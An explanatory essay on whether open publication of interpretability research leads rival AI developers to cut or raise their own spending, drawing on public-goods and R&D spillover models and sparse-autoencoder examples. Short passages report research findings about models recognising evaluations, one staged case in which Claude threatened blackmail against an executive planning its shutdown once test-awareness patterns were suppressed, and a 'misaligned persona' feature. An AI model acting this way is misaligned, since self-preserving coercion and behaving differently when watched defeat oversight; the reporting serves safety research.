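# Free-riding on published interpretability research: does open publication discourage rival AI developers from investing?

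## What is published, and why it might discourage or encourage competitors

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, and some of them publish a good part of their interpretability work, most prominently Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Competitors can read the papers, run the code and try the methods on their own models without paying. They might then spend less on interpretability, since another company is already doing the work, or they might spend more, since that company has set a standard they would be embarrassed to miss. Both effects are plausible, so a developer that wants the whole industry to be safer has a reason to publish and a reason not to.

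### What interpretability research finds

Interpretability research is needed because developers train language models instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers, called a neural network, until it produces good text. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of the safety research organisation Redwood Research compares this to growing something. The developer has access to every number in the model but cannot explain most of what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. The survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the branch that explains behaviour through specific features (internal patterns that stand for something a person could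 name) and the circuits that features form when they act on one another.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) gives an example of such an explanation. Researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer 8, the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to legs, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers used a technique they named the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. The pattern for "spider" became active partway through the computation, and when the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. That change is evidence that the model was using the pattern, which the correlation alone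 would not have shown. In a similar experiment, one edit replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency.

This matters for catastrophic risk because some of the worst outcomes that researchers worry about involve a capable model that pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this. Developers mostly check a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does, which is a weak test for concealment. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens it to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often tell a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. The Jacobian lens gave an example of a model recognising a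 test. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down but never did, so it would have passed a test of behaviour alone. The lens showed the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" active before the model had written a word, and when the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with being tested, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

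It is uncertain how far interpretability methods can go. Barez and colleagues say it is not clear whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. Anthropic calls its own lens imperfect because it can only pick out concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word). Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how strategies that had worked on very small models failed on real ones, and how different teams mapping the same model reported different results. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons.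 Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that such readings can guarantee a complete picture. These doubts make free-riding harder to infer, because a company that spends little on interpretability may be relying on a competitor's work or may simply think the research is not worth funding.

### The forms publication takes

A paper is usually the centre of a release, but it is often a small part of what outsiders can use. With the July paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic released code for the core methods and helped to build an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. The demonstration runs on open-weight models, whose trained numbers anyone may download. Anthropic also invited commentaries from outside experts. One was by Nanda, a researcher at a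 direct competitor, and included a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, so Nanda had the method working by the time the public read about it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

Some publications are much less finished. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts a model's internal states into clusters and fits a separate lens to each, which mostly serves to discard the noisy ones. *Circuits Updates* presents its results as similar to preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. Even so, the code, the fitted lenses and a demonstration are public.

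A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a larger model's internal activations to separate the mixture. It turns a list of activation values **x** into a much longer list **c** = ReLU(M**x** + **b**), where M and **b** are learned in training and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A second step must rebuild **x** from **c**, while training also pushes most entries of **c** towards zero. The few entries that remain active for a given piece of text are its features, which people can often label, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, and he thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

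A developer can publish the recipe for such a dictionary or the dictionary itself. Google published the dictionaries themselves in Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as an open-source suite for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Anyone who downloads the suite avoids the cost of training those dictionaries, but they were made for Gemma 3, so a rival that wants a dictionary for its own model still has to train one.

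Three frontier developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have an established record of publishing interpretability research. Anthropic has put at least 35 interpretability posts on its research page. In December 2026 it also published its research agenda. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had moved from the long-term goal of fully understanding models towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a comparable change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution the team can measure. At OpenAI, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find what the company calls a "misaligned persona" feature inside GPT-4o. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in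 *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, later used the same kind of tool to study the mechanisms behind unwanted outputs. This record establishes that the three companies do interpretability research, but not how much each spends on it, because budgets are less visible from outside than papers.

### Public goods, free-riding and spillovers

Economists call something a public good if one person's use does not diminish it and others cannot easily be kept from using it, as with street lighting. A published interpretability method comes close. When OpenAI applies a method from an Anthropic paper, the method remains just as useful to Anthropic, and once the paper and code are online, Anthropic has no practical way to charge for them. A developer can keep an unpublished method secret, so it has some choice about whether its research becomes a public good.

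The spillover from research is the benefit that other firms get without paying for it, and the private return is the benefit to the firm that did the research. Interpretability research may bring a private return by helping a developer catch a fault in its model before release, or win customers in fields such as mortgage lending, where the law can require an explanation for each decision. Publication increases the spillover. It may reduce the private return if competitors catch up, or increase it if the papers attract researchers and customers.

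Free-riding means benefiting from a good that others pay for and, because they supply it, contributing less than one otherwise would. Dupre la Tour and Mossing credit the sparse-autoencoder method to outside papers, one of them from Anthropic, as well as to OpenAI's own work. OpenAI's use of that outside work is a spillover, but it would be free-riding only if OpenAI had cut its own research, or declined to expand it, because Anthropic was supplying the results.

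Published research can discourage or encourage a rival's investment, depending on how it affects the rival's next project. Suppose Google DeepMind had planned to develop a tool for reading intermediate steps of reasoning, but drops the plan because Anthropic's lens is good enough. Anthropic's research is then a substitute for Google DeepMind's. If the lens instead makes a new project worth starting, such as a study of how Google's models behave when they recognise a test, it is a complement, because it makes Google DeepMind want to spend more. One paper can have both effects inside the same company.

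### Two predictions about competitors' spending

On the free-riding view, competitors spend less on interpretability than they would if the work had stayed private. The formal argument for this comes from models in which each firm treats the others' research as a partial substitute for its own. A related worry is that audiences will come to see safety papers as public relations, which would give competitors less reason to fund real safety research. On the norm-setting view, competitors spend more than they otherwise would, because visible work by one developer changes what employees, customers and governments expect of the rest. Amodei clearly hopes for this. In the same essay he notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have some interpretability efforts, urges them to put more resources into this work, and adds that competitors who dislike the idea of Anthropic gaining a commercial advantage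 from interpretability should invest more too.

Free-riding means that a competitor spends less when the research is public than it would have spent over the same period had the research stayed private, and norm-setting means that it spends more. Nobody can observe what it would have spent, and its spending before publication is not the same thing. Suppose a company spent $10 million on interpretability in the year before a major release and $14 million in the year after. This looks like encouragement, but if its models were becoming more capable and harder to supervise, it might have spent $20 million had it been forced to develop the methods alone. In that case, publication reduced its spending by $6 million. Conversely, a fall from $10 million to $8 million is consistent with encouragement if disappointing results would otherwise have brought the budget down to $5 million. The field has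 had both disappointing results and new reasons for urgency, so simple before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence here.

A competitor can spend less on interpretability and still end up knowing more. Suppose the company that would have spent $20 million gains one unit of useful knowledge for each million it spends, and publication gives it another 12 units that it can understand and apply. If it cuts its budget to $13 million and none of its own work overlaps with what it read, it ends up with 25 units. It has spent 35% less than it would have without publication and has 25% more knowledge. The free-riding prediction is correct in this case, but the company is better able to tell whether its model is deceiving anyone. Spending can also rise without any gain in knowledge, for example if the extra money goes on demonstrations for show or on higher salaries for the same researchers.

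Whether using interpretability methods or spending on research into them matters more depends on the timescale. For a model due for release next month, it matters whether the developer has methods that work and uses them, wherever they came from. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda lists Anthropic's work on Claude's awareness of being tested as the first case study that influenced his approach, which suggests that knowledge does travel between rivals in this way. Over a longer period, somebody has to produce the next set of methods, so spending becomes important again. Companies that rely on one developer's programme are also exposed to its changes of plan. For example, after Lindsey's announcement, a competitor that had left the long-term study of full mechanisms to Anthropic would have reason to reconsider.

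### The dispute over careful developers at the frontier

The question about publication is part of a larger disagreement over whether it helps to have a safety-minded company among those building the most powerful AI systems. Supporters argue that such a company can pressure the others by showing that responsible practice is compatible with commercial success. Anthropic calls this idea a "race to the top". Critics reply that the company adds another competitor to a race that is already too fast, and that its reputation for care makes the race look more acceptable than it is.

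In October 2026, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed his complaints about Anthropic, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They include the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy use of AI to speed up its own AI research, and a revised safety policy that drops its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of his own, including support for California's frontier AI law, aggressive filtering of biological information, and a delay to the release of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices to do these things but is still not persuaded that they are enough.

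Neither list shows what the other companies would have done without Anthropic, and the larger argument depends on that. Influence by example matters a good deal here because, as Bengio and colleagues note, most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. Publishing interpretability research is one of the easier forms of that influence to trace, since papers have dates and later papers cite them. But it is relevant to only part of the disagreement. Even if publication did lead OpenAI and Google DeepMind to spend more on interpretability, a critic could still argue that the extra research does not make up for how much Anthropic's commercial success speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

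## Why free knowledge can lower a competitor's spending

The free-riding argument for AI developers starts from a difference between capability failures and safety failures. If ChatGPT cannot solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can show that Claude solves it, and the customer switches. If ChatGPT blackmails a customer, Anthropic will find it hard to show that Claude is any safer, because such failures are so rare that a few demonstrations without one prove little. The customer may lose confidence in AI products generally, including Anthropic's. Safety failures are also harder to recover from, because a large enough catastrophe would leave no customers at all, whereas someone with an unsolved problem can take it to another company.

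On this account, a developer loses sales when it helps a competitor's model become more capable, but protects its own business when it helps that model become safer. Developers would therefore share safety research and keep capability research to themselves. They would also spend too little on safety research, because each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a $10 million safety project would spare three equally large developers $24 million in lost business, or $8 million each. None would pay for it alone, although together they would be $14 million better off.

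The argument is weakest where customers can see the results of safety work for themselves. A model that refuses a reasonable request is no better to the person asking than one that can't carry it out, and a competitor's model that answers is visibly better. Making refusals more accurate therefore wins customers much as a capability improvement does. But safety research now covers far more than refusals, and interpretability is mostly invisible to customers, except those who need a reason for each decision, such as mortgage lenders.

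Even if the argument is right, it shows only that developers spend less on safety than would be best for the industry, which they might do whether or not anyone publishes. Whether publication itself lowers a competitor's spending is a separate question, and economists who study research treat it as one.

### Research as an underpriced good

The general argument for underinvestment predates the AI industry. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated invention as the production of information, which is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to reuse. Any charge excludes some people who would have benefited at almost no cost to anyone, so the efficient price is close to zero. But a price of zero gives the producer no reward. Patents and secrecy let the producer charge, and the more effective they are, the less the knowledge is used.

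Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value until they know it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Research is risky, and firms cannot easily insure against failed projects. Arrow concluded that private firms will invest less in research than is ideal, and he expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose results are mostly used in other research.

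Much interpretability research costs far more to develop than to reuse. Anthropic paid researchers to develop the Jacobian lens, while the next user needs little more than the code and some computing time. Anthropic made the method free by publishing it, which is efficient for a method that already exists but doesn't fund the development of new ones.

Arrow compares what a market produces with what an ideal arrangement would produce, so the comparison concerns the incentives of whoever does the research. It does not show whether a free result substitutes for a competitor's own research or complements it. That depends on how much additional knowledge is worth to a company that already has some.

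### When one developer pays for everyone

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) presents the standard model of voluntary contributions to a public good. Each participant divides its wealth between its own uses and a contribution to the public good, taking everyone else's contributions as given. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant would want to change its contribution alone. Under weak assumptions, there is exactly one equilibrium.

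A simple model has three developers, A, B and C. G is the stock of interpretability knowledge available to a developer, measured in units that cost 1 each to produce. The developer's benefit is v × ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm and v measures how much it values the knowledge. Its payoff is this benefit minus its own spending. One more unit of knowledge is worth v/G, which shrinks as the stock grows. A developer spends on research as long as v/G is greater than 1, the cost of a unit, so it stops when G equals v. In this example, v is 6 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C.

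If all three keep their research private, each builds its own stock, so A spends 6, B spends 3 and C spends 2. If they share everything, they all add to one stock, which A still wants to reach 6. With 6 units available, another unit is worth 3/6 = 0.5 to B and 2/6 = 0.33 to C, so neither will pay 1 for it.

| | A | B | C | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value placed on knowledge (v) | 6 | 3 | 2 | |
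| Spending when research is private | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Knowledge when research is private | 6 | 3 | 2 | |
| Spending when research is shared | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge when research is shared | 6 | 6 | 6 | |

B would not keep paying its 3 units while A paid the other 3. A would be content with that split, since the total would still be 6, but B's last unit costs 1 and is worth only half that to B. B would cut back, A would replace whatever B had cut, and A would end up paying for everything.

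When A shares its research, the combined spending of B and C falls from 5 to 0, while B's knowledge doubles and C's triples. As the free-riding argument predicts, the competitors spend less because A shares, and total spending is too low. With 6 units in the stock, one more would be worth 11/6 = 1.83 to the three developers together and would cost 1. They would gain by adding to the shared stock G until 11/G = 1, which means a stock of 11. Private research also costs 11 in total, a coincidence produced by the logarithm, but it yields three overlapping stocks, the largest of which is 6.

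A neither gains nor loses, because it spends 6 and has 6 units of knowledge in both cases. Its reason for publishing must therefore be something this model leaves out, such as concern about what happens if B's AI system goes wrong.

B's response is just as strong when A publishes only part of its work. Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (1990) shows that in a model of this kind, each unit one participant contributes reduces the other's contribution by exactly one unit, until the other contributes nothing. If A published 1 unit, B would spend 2 of its own, and if A published 3, B would spend nothing.

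This one-for-one replacement assumes that money is equally valuable to a developer however much it has left for other purposes. The general model, which Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) review in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, is less extreme. Each contributor acts as though other people's contributions had been added to its own wealth, then chooses the total it wants out of the larger sum. For example, a developer with a budget of 100 might always want interpretability knowledge equal to 20% of its wealth. Alone, it spends 20. If competitors publish 10 units, its wealth is in effect 110, so it wants 22 units in total and pays for 12 of them, which is 8 less than it spent alone. It stops contributing only when competitors publish 25 or more.

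The order of contributions also matters, because a developer publishes its work before competitors decide how to respond. Varian compared participants who contribute at the same time with participants who contribute in turn, and found that taking turns can make free-riding worse, because the first mover can commit to contributing little or nothing and leave the rest to whoever follows. With the logarithmic benefit used here, the first mover prefers to do this whenever the second values the good more than 1/e (about 37%) as much as the first does.

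B values interpretability half as much as A does, which is above the threshold. If A could commit to doing no interpretability research, B would supply 3 units, and A's payoff would be 6 × ln 3 = 6.6, compared with 6 × ln 6 − 6 = 4.8 when A supplies 6 units. The stock would fall by half. If B's v were 2, A would get only 6 × ln 2 = 4.2 by doing no research, so it would supply the 6 units.

Varian points out that a threat to contribute nothing is not credible when everyone decides at once. It is not very credible among AI developers either, because a company can always restart a research programme. A company whose chief executive has publicly called interpretability urgent would also struggle to convince competitors that it will stop. Competitors leave the work to the developer that cares most about it.

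### When developers also compete for customers

In the three-developer example, B has no reason to worry that A's research will win customers from it. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, built a model in which competition for customers and the spillover of research both matter. Two firms sell the same product. They first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce, and research makes production cheaper. If the firms produce quantities q₁ and q₂, the price is a − (q₁ + q₂), so it falls by 1 for every extra unit on the market. When the firms do x₁ and x₂ units of research, the first firm's cost for each unit it produces is

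c − x₁ − b × x₂

and the second firm's cost is the mirror image. The spillover share b runs from 0, when a firm's research helps only itself, to 1, when it helps the other firm just as much. Doing x units of research costs kx²/2, so each additional unit of research is more expensive than the one before.

The way to solve the model is to start from the end. Once the research is done, each firm chooses the quantity that earns it most given the other's quantity, which leads to

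q₁ = [(a − c) + (2 − b)x₁ + (2b − 1)x₂] / 3.

The first firm's profit, before it pays for research, is q₁². A cut in the firm's own cost raises its sales twice as much as an equal cut in its competitor's cost reduces them. Each unit of the firm's research lowers its own cost by one unit and its competitor's by b, which gives the term (2 − b). Each unit of the competitor's research lowers the first firm's cost by b and the competitor's own by one unit, which gives the term (2b − 1). The competitor's research therefore reduces the first firm's sales when b is below 1/2 and increases them when b is above 1/2.

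Sales matter because a saving on each unit is worth more to a firm that makes more units. Setting the gain from one more unit of research equal to its cost gives the amount the first firm will choose:

x₁ = (2 − b)[(a − c) + (2b − 1)x₂] / [4.5k − (2 − b)²].

Suppose a − c is 100 and k is 2. These values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for AI companies. If b is 0, each extra unit of research by the competitor leads the first firm to do 0.4 units less, so the competitor's research is a substitute for its own. If b is 1/2, the competitor's research doesn't affect how much the first firm does. If b is 1, each extra unit leads the first firm to do 0.125 units more, so the competitor's research is a complement.

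Both firms face the same problem, so they choose the same amount, and that amount is

x = (a − c)(2 − b) / [4.5k − (2 − b)(1 + b)].

| Spillover share b | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by each firm | 28.6 | 22.2 | 14.3 |
| What each firm pays for it | 816 | 494 | 204 |
| Reduction in each firm's unit cost | 28.6 | 33.3 | 28.6 |
| Research by each firm if they chose jointly | 12.5 | 22.2 | 40.0 |

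Compared with no spillovers (b = 0), full spillovers (b = 1) cut each firm's research by half and its research spending by three quarters. Each firm gets the same reduction in unit cost in both cases, because the research it receives exactly makes up for the research it no longer does. The reduction is greatest at b = 0.5.

At b = 1 the firms' research efforts are complements, yet in the table each firm does less research than at any lower value of b. This is consistent with the switch at b = 1/2, which describes how a firm reacts when its competitor does more research while b stays the same. Publication raises b, so more of the benefit of a firm's own research goes to its competitor, which lowers the price at which both firms sell. A firm can do more research in response to each new result from its competitor and still do less than it would if both firms kept their results secret.

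If the two firms chose their research together, as in a joint venture, each would count the benefit to the other. At b = 1 they would each choose 40 units, nearly three times what they choose separately. At b = 0 they would choose less than they do separately, because part of what a firm gains from private research is sales taken from its competitor. In a correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) confirm that separate firms do more research than cooperating firms when spillovers are small. They add that the spillover share depends partly on the kind of research, since general, early-stage results are harder to keep private than specific applied development. For interpretability, this would put b near 1 for a general technique such as the sparse autoencoder and much lower for a dictionary trained on a developer's own model.

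The model assumes that research leaks equally in both directions, but the question about Anthropic concerns a developer that publishes much more than its competitors. In the extreme case, where one firm publishes everything and the other publishes nothing, the same inputs give a fall in the publishing firm's research from 28.6 units to 7.1 and a rise in its competitor's to 42.9. The competitor has lower costs and sells more, so it gains more from each further saving, which it doesn't have to share. Firms in the table therefore do less research as spillovers grow because their own results leak, not because they receive the other firm's results.

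This is the opposite of what happens to B and C, because the two models make different assumptions about the value of knowledge. In the first, each further unit of knowledge is worth less than the last, so a gift from A leaves B with little reason to buy more. In the second, a unit of research lowers a firm's cost by the same amount however much the firm already knows. Interpretability probably lies somewhere between them. A developer that needs one working test for whether its model recognises evaluations may stop once a competitor has published one. A developer trying to understand a model well enough to rule out hidden aims still needs far more knowledge.

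The second model is also a poor fit for interpretability, which does not obviously make each chatbot answer cheaper to produce. The model fits best where interpretability improves a product that customers pay for. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin describe their own analysis as very partial.

### Whether developers spend safety gains on speed

So far, developers have saved money by using published research, but they could also use it to take more risk. If published interpretability research makes each month of safety work more effective, a developer may decide to build more capable models sooner and lose part of the safety gain.

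Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how large this effect could be in a model of three competing labs. The model covers the period between an AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning and an AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research, puts a fixed 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Reaching the second AI sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time to build up the safety knowledge that reduces the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three.

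In the baseline scenario, the labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, get through the period in 18 months, and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan takes most of these assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer any of the numbers as estimates of actual risk.

Gan defines the safety yield as the knowledge that a month of safety research produces. Good interpretability methods might raise it to 1.25 times the baseline if they became available to every lab at once. If the labs didn't change their behaviour, the probability of catastrophe would then fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. Doubling the yield would lower the probability to 32% if behaviour didn't change, but lowers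 it only to 44% once the labs respond. Across the higher yields that Gan tries, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

The labs speed up because delay becomes less useful to them. In the baseline, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the lab's measure of accumulated risk by at least 8.3 percentage points. This threshold is high because the lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but keeps all of its improved chance of winning. When safety research is more productive, it has already removed more of the danger, so another month removes less and the labs stop delaying sooner. Some of this speedup would happen without rivalry. If a common rule set one research share for all three labs, they would also put more into capability research, though far less than when they compete, and the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 5.8% to 4.9%.

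None of this is evidence of free-riding on safety spending, because Gan deliberately fixes the labs' safety spending. Computing power that serves customers has no value in the labs' objective, so a lab free to choose would move it into safety research, and the question of how much to spend on safety would be trivial.

The model can still be used to estimate the effect of a cut in safety spending, if one occurred. Gan assumes that half of a lab's baseline safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power the lab devotes to safety. Under that formula, a lab whose better methods yield 1.25 times as much safety learning would lose the whole gain if it cut its safety share from 5% to 1.8%, even before accounting for any increase in speed.

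Better safety research does not make developers race faster in every model. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how quickly to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, with a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold. In this model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms can advance faster while staying within the threshold and so give up less by holding back.

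Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race at full speed, and racing above the threshold carries a constant 3% yearly risk of a disaster that ends both businesses. If the threshold rises at half of full speed, holding back lowers their growth by 5 percentage points a year, which is more than the risk they avoid, so racing is worth more to them. If it rises at 80% of full speed, holding back lowers their growth by only 2 points, which is less than the risk they avoid, so restraint is worth more. In this second case the firms still use faster safety progress to advance capabilities faster, but without adding risk.

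The models differ in what safety progress does for a developer. In Gan's model, labs face some danger at every level of capability, and every month saved improves their chance of winning, so they always have a reason to go a little faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face no danger while they stay within the threshold, so they have something definite to gain by slowing down. The effect of interpretability research may depend largely on whether it produces a clear standard that a model either meets or fails, such as a reliable test for hidden aims, or only reduces uncertainty gradually. Safety progress comes from outside in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the model can't be used to tell whether firms would pay for it either.

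### How much depends on the assumptions

The strongest version of the free-riding result, in which A pays for all the research and its competitors stop investing, depends on three assumptions: that A's research is as useful to B and C as it is to A, that the only benefit of research is the knowledge it adds to the shared pool, and that published work costs nothing to use.

The first assumption matters less for spending than for knowledge. Suppose a unit of research done elsewhere is worth a quarter of a unit of a developer's own. With v still at 6, 3 and 2, A now spends 5.6, B spends 1.6 and C spends 0.2. B and C together spend 1.8 instead of the 5 they would spend without publication, a cut of nearly two thirds. Each still stops when its usable stock reaches the level it originally wanted, 3 for B and 2 for C, so publication lowers their spending without raising their knowledge. If half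 the value gets through, B and C stop spending entirely, and B still knows no more than it would without publication. B ends up better informed only if more than half gets through. Research that is only moderately useful to others therefore leads to a much worse outcome than the one in the table above.

The assumption that research brings no private return is harder to defend. Under it, a developer values its own research only for what it adds to a shared stock. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, argued that this view of contributors has "untenable implications" and that economists should re-examine why people contribute. One odd implication, found in Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's own results, is that moving a small amount of wealth between contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged, because the one who gains wealth gives more and the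 one who loses it gives less by the same amount. Under this assumption, if investors moved $5 million from one developer that funds open interpretability research to another, the field would end up with as much research as before.

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that the same assumption fails to describe charity. The model implies that the fraction of people who give shrinks towards zero as the number of possible donors grows. This does not happen, and Andreoni concluded that a realistic model has to include other motives for giving. Similarly, the simple model predicts exactly one contributor when AI developers value the research unequally, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish interpretability research. The model could allow for this if the three happened to value the research equally, since Varian shows that equal participants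 can divide the contributions in many ways. It seems likelier that each gets something from its own research that it could not get by reading a competitor's.

The numbers change a good deal if v stays at 6, 3 and 2 but each developer also receives a private return of r × ln g, where g is its own research spending and r scales the return.

| Size of private return (r) | B and C's spending, research private | B and C's spending, research shared | Reduction |
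|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 57% |
| 6 | 17 | 13.6 | 20% |

When r is 1, all three developers contribute, and even A cuts its spending, from 7 to 4.6, because it can now rely partly on the others. When r is 6, sharing still lowers the competitors' spending, but only by a fifth. In this version, some free-riding remains however large the private return is, because published knowledge always replaces some of what a developer would have paid to find out, but the effect can become too small to matter much. How much sharing reduces spending therefore depends on how much of interpretability's value comes from studying one's own model. If a developer mostly wants to know whether the model it is about to release is deceiving its users, it can learn a method from a competitor's finding about a different model, but it can't learn from that finding whether its own model is deceptive.

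The third assumption, that published work is free to use, also exaggerates free-riding. A company needs skilled researchers to reproduce a method and adapt it to its own model, and it may lose them if it cuts its interpretability budget.

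## What a competitor can and cannot take from published work

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest example of what it takes to use published interpretability work, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published figures on the scale of theirs.

### What transfers

Competitors can most easily take the knowledge that a method works. A team that doesn't know whether sparse autoencoders can scale to a commercial model has to risk its budget to find out. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that they had trained one with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. Other developers could then plan a similar project with much less risk that it would fail at that size.

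Competitors can also take the training recipe. In large autoencoders, many features stop responding to anything during training, which wastes the computing power spent on them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, and they cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million features were still alive. They reduced the problem by setting the starting values of the step that finds the features to mirror those of the step that rebuilds the activations, and by training dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Only 7% of features died in their largest autoencoder. Google DeepMind set the starting values the same way for Gemma Scope, its first public suite of autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) credits both the OpenAI paper and an Anthropic update for the technique.

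Developers also publish code and, less often, finished dictionaries. OpenAI released its code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an old model with public weights. For the GPT-4 autoencoder it released only a viewer. The autoencoder itself would have been of little use to a competitor without access to GPT-4's activations. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope on its open Gemma 2 models and released it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders and more than 30 million features. Competitors can use them to train new staff or to try out a technique before paying to build the same tools for their own models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that researchers have used the first suite to study hallucination and to identify secret knowledge in a model. Their results are about Gemma, though some of the techniques may work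 elsewhere.

### What each developer has to build for itself

A dictionary describes only the model it came from. An autoencoder takes a fixed-length list of activation values, so it cannot run on a model whose lists are longer or shorter. If the lengths happen to match, the autoencoder will run, but the 1,000th value in Claude's list has no particular relation to the 1,000th value in Gemini's, because training gives each model its own internal code. A discovery about one model therefore only suggests what might be true of another.

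The evidence for this is mostly indirect and comes from what developers do with their own models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes separate autoencoders for every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models (five sizes, each in a base and a chat version), even though one company built all ten. The team made the chat versions' autoencoders by training the base versions' autoencoders further, so some of the work carried over from a model to its direct descendant. OpenAI also trained a new autoencoder for its work on the "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains that researchers trained it on the GPT-4o base model and then applied it to later versions of the same base. An autoencoder seems to stay useful while a developer keeps building on one base model, and to need replacing when the developer moves to another.

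| Project | Date | Published scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | June 2024 | One layer, 16 million features, 40 billion tokens of text |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope | August 2024 | More than 400 autoencoders, over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, about 20 pebibytes of stored activations |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | June 2025 | One layer, 2.1 million features, 136 billion tokens of text |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Over 1 trillion trained parameters, about 110 petabytes of stored data |

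Google DeepMind's second suite needed about five times as much storage as its first. Autoencoders are trained on a model's activations, which take up far more space than the text that produced them. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that the activations for 8 billion tokens, at a single location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, fill about 100 tebibytes. They stored the activations because keeping them for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Training one autoencoder on that model without delays meant reading more than a gibibyte from disk every second, so the team built a system of shared servers to supply several training jobs at once. A competitor can read how they did this, but it still needs engineers who can build an equivalent system on its own hardware.

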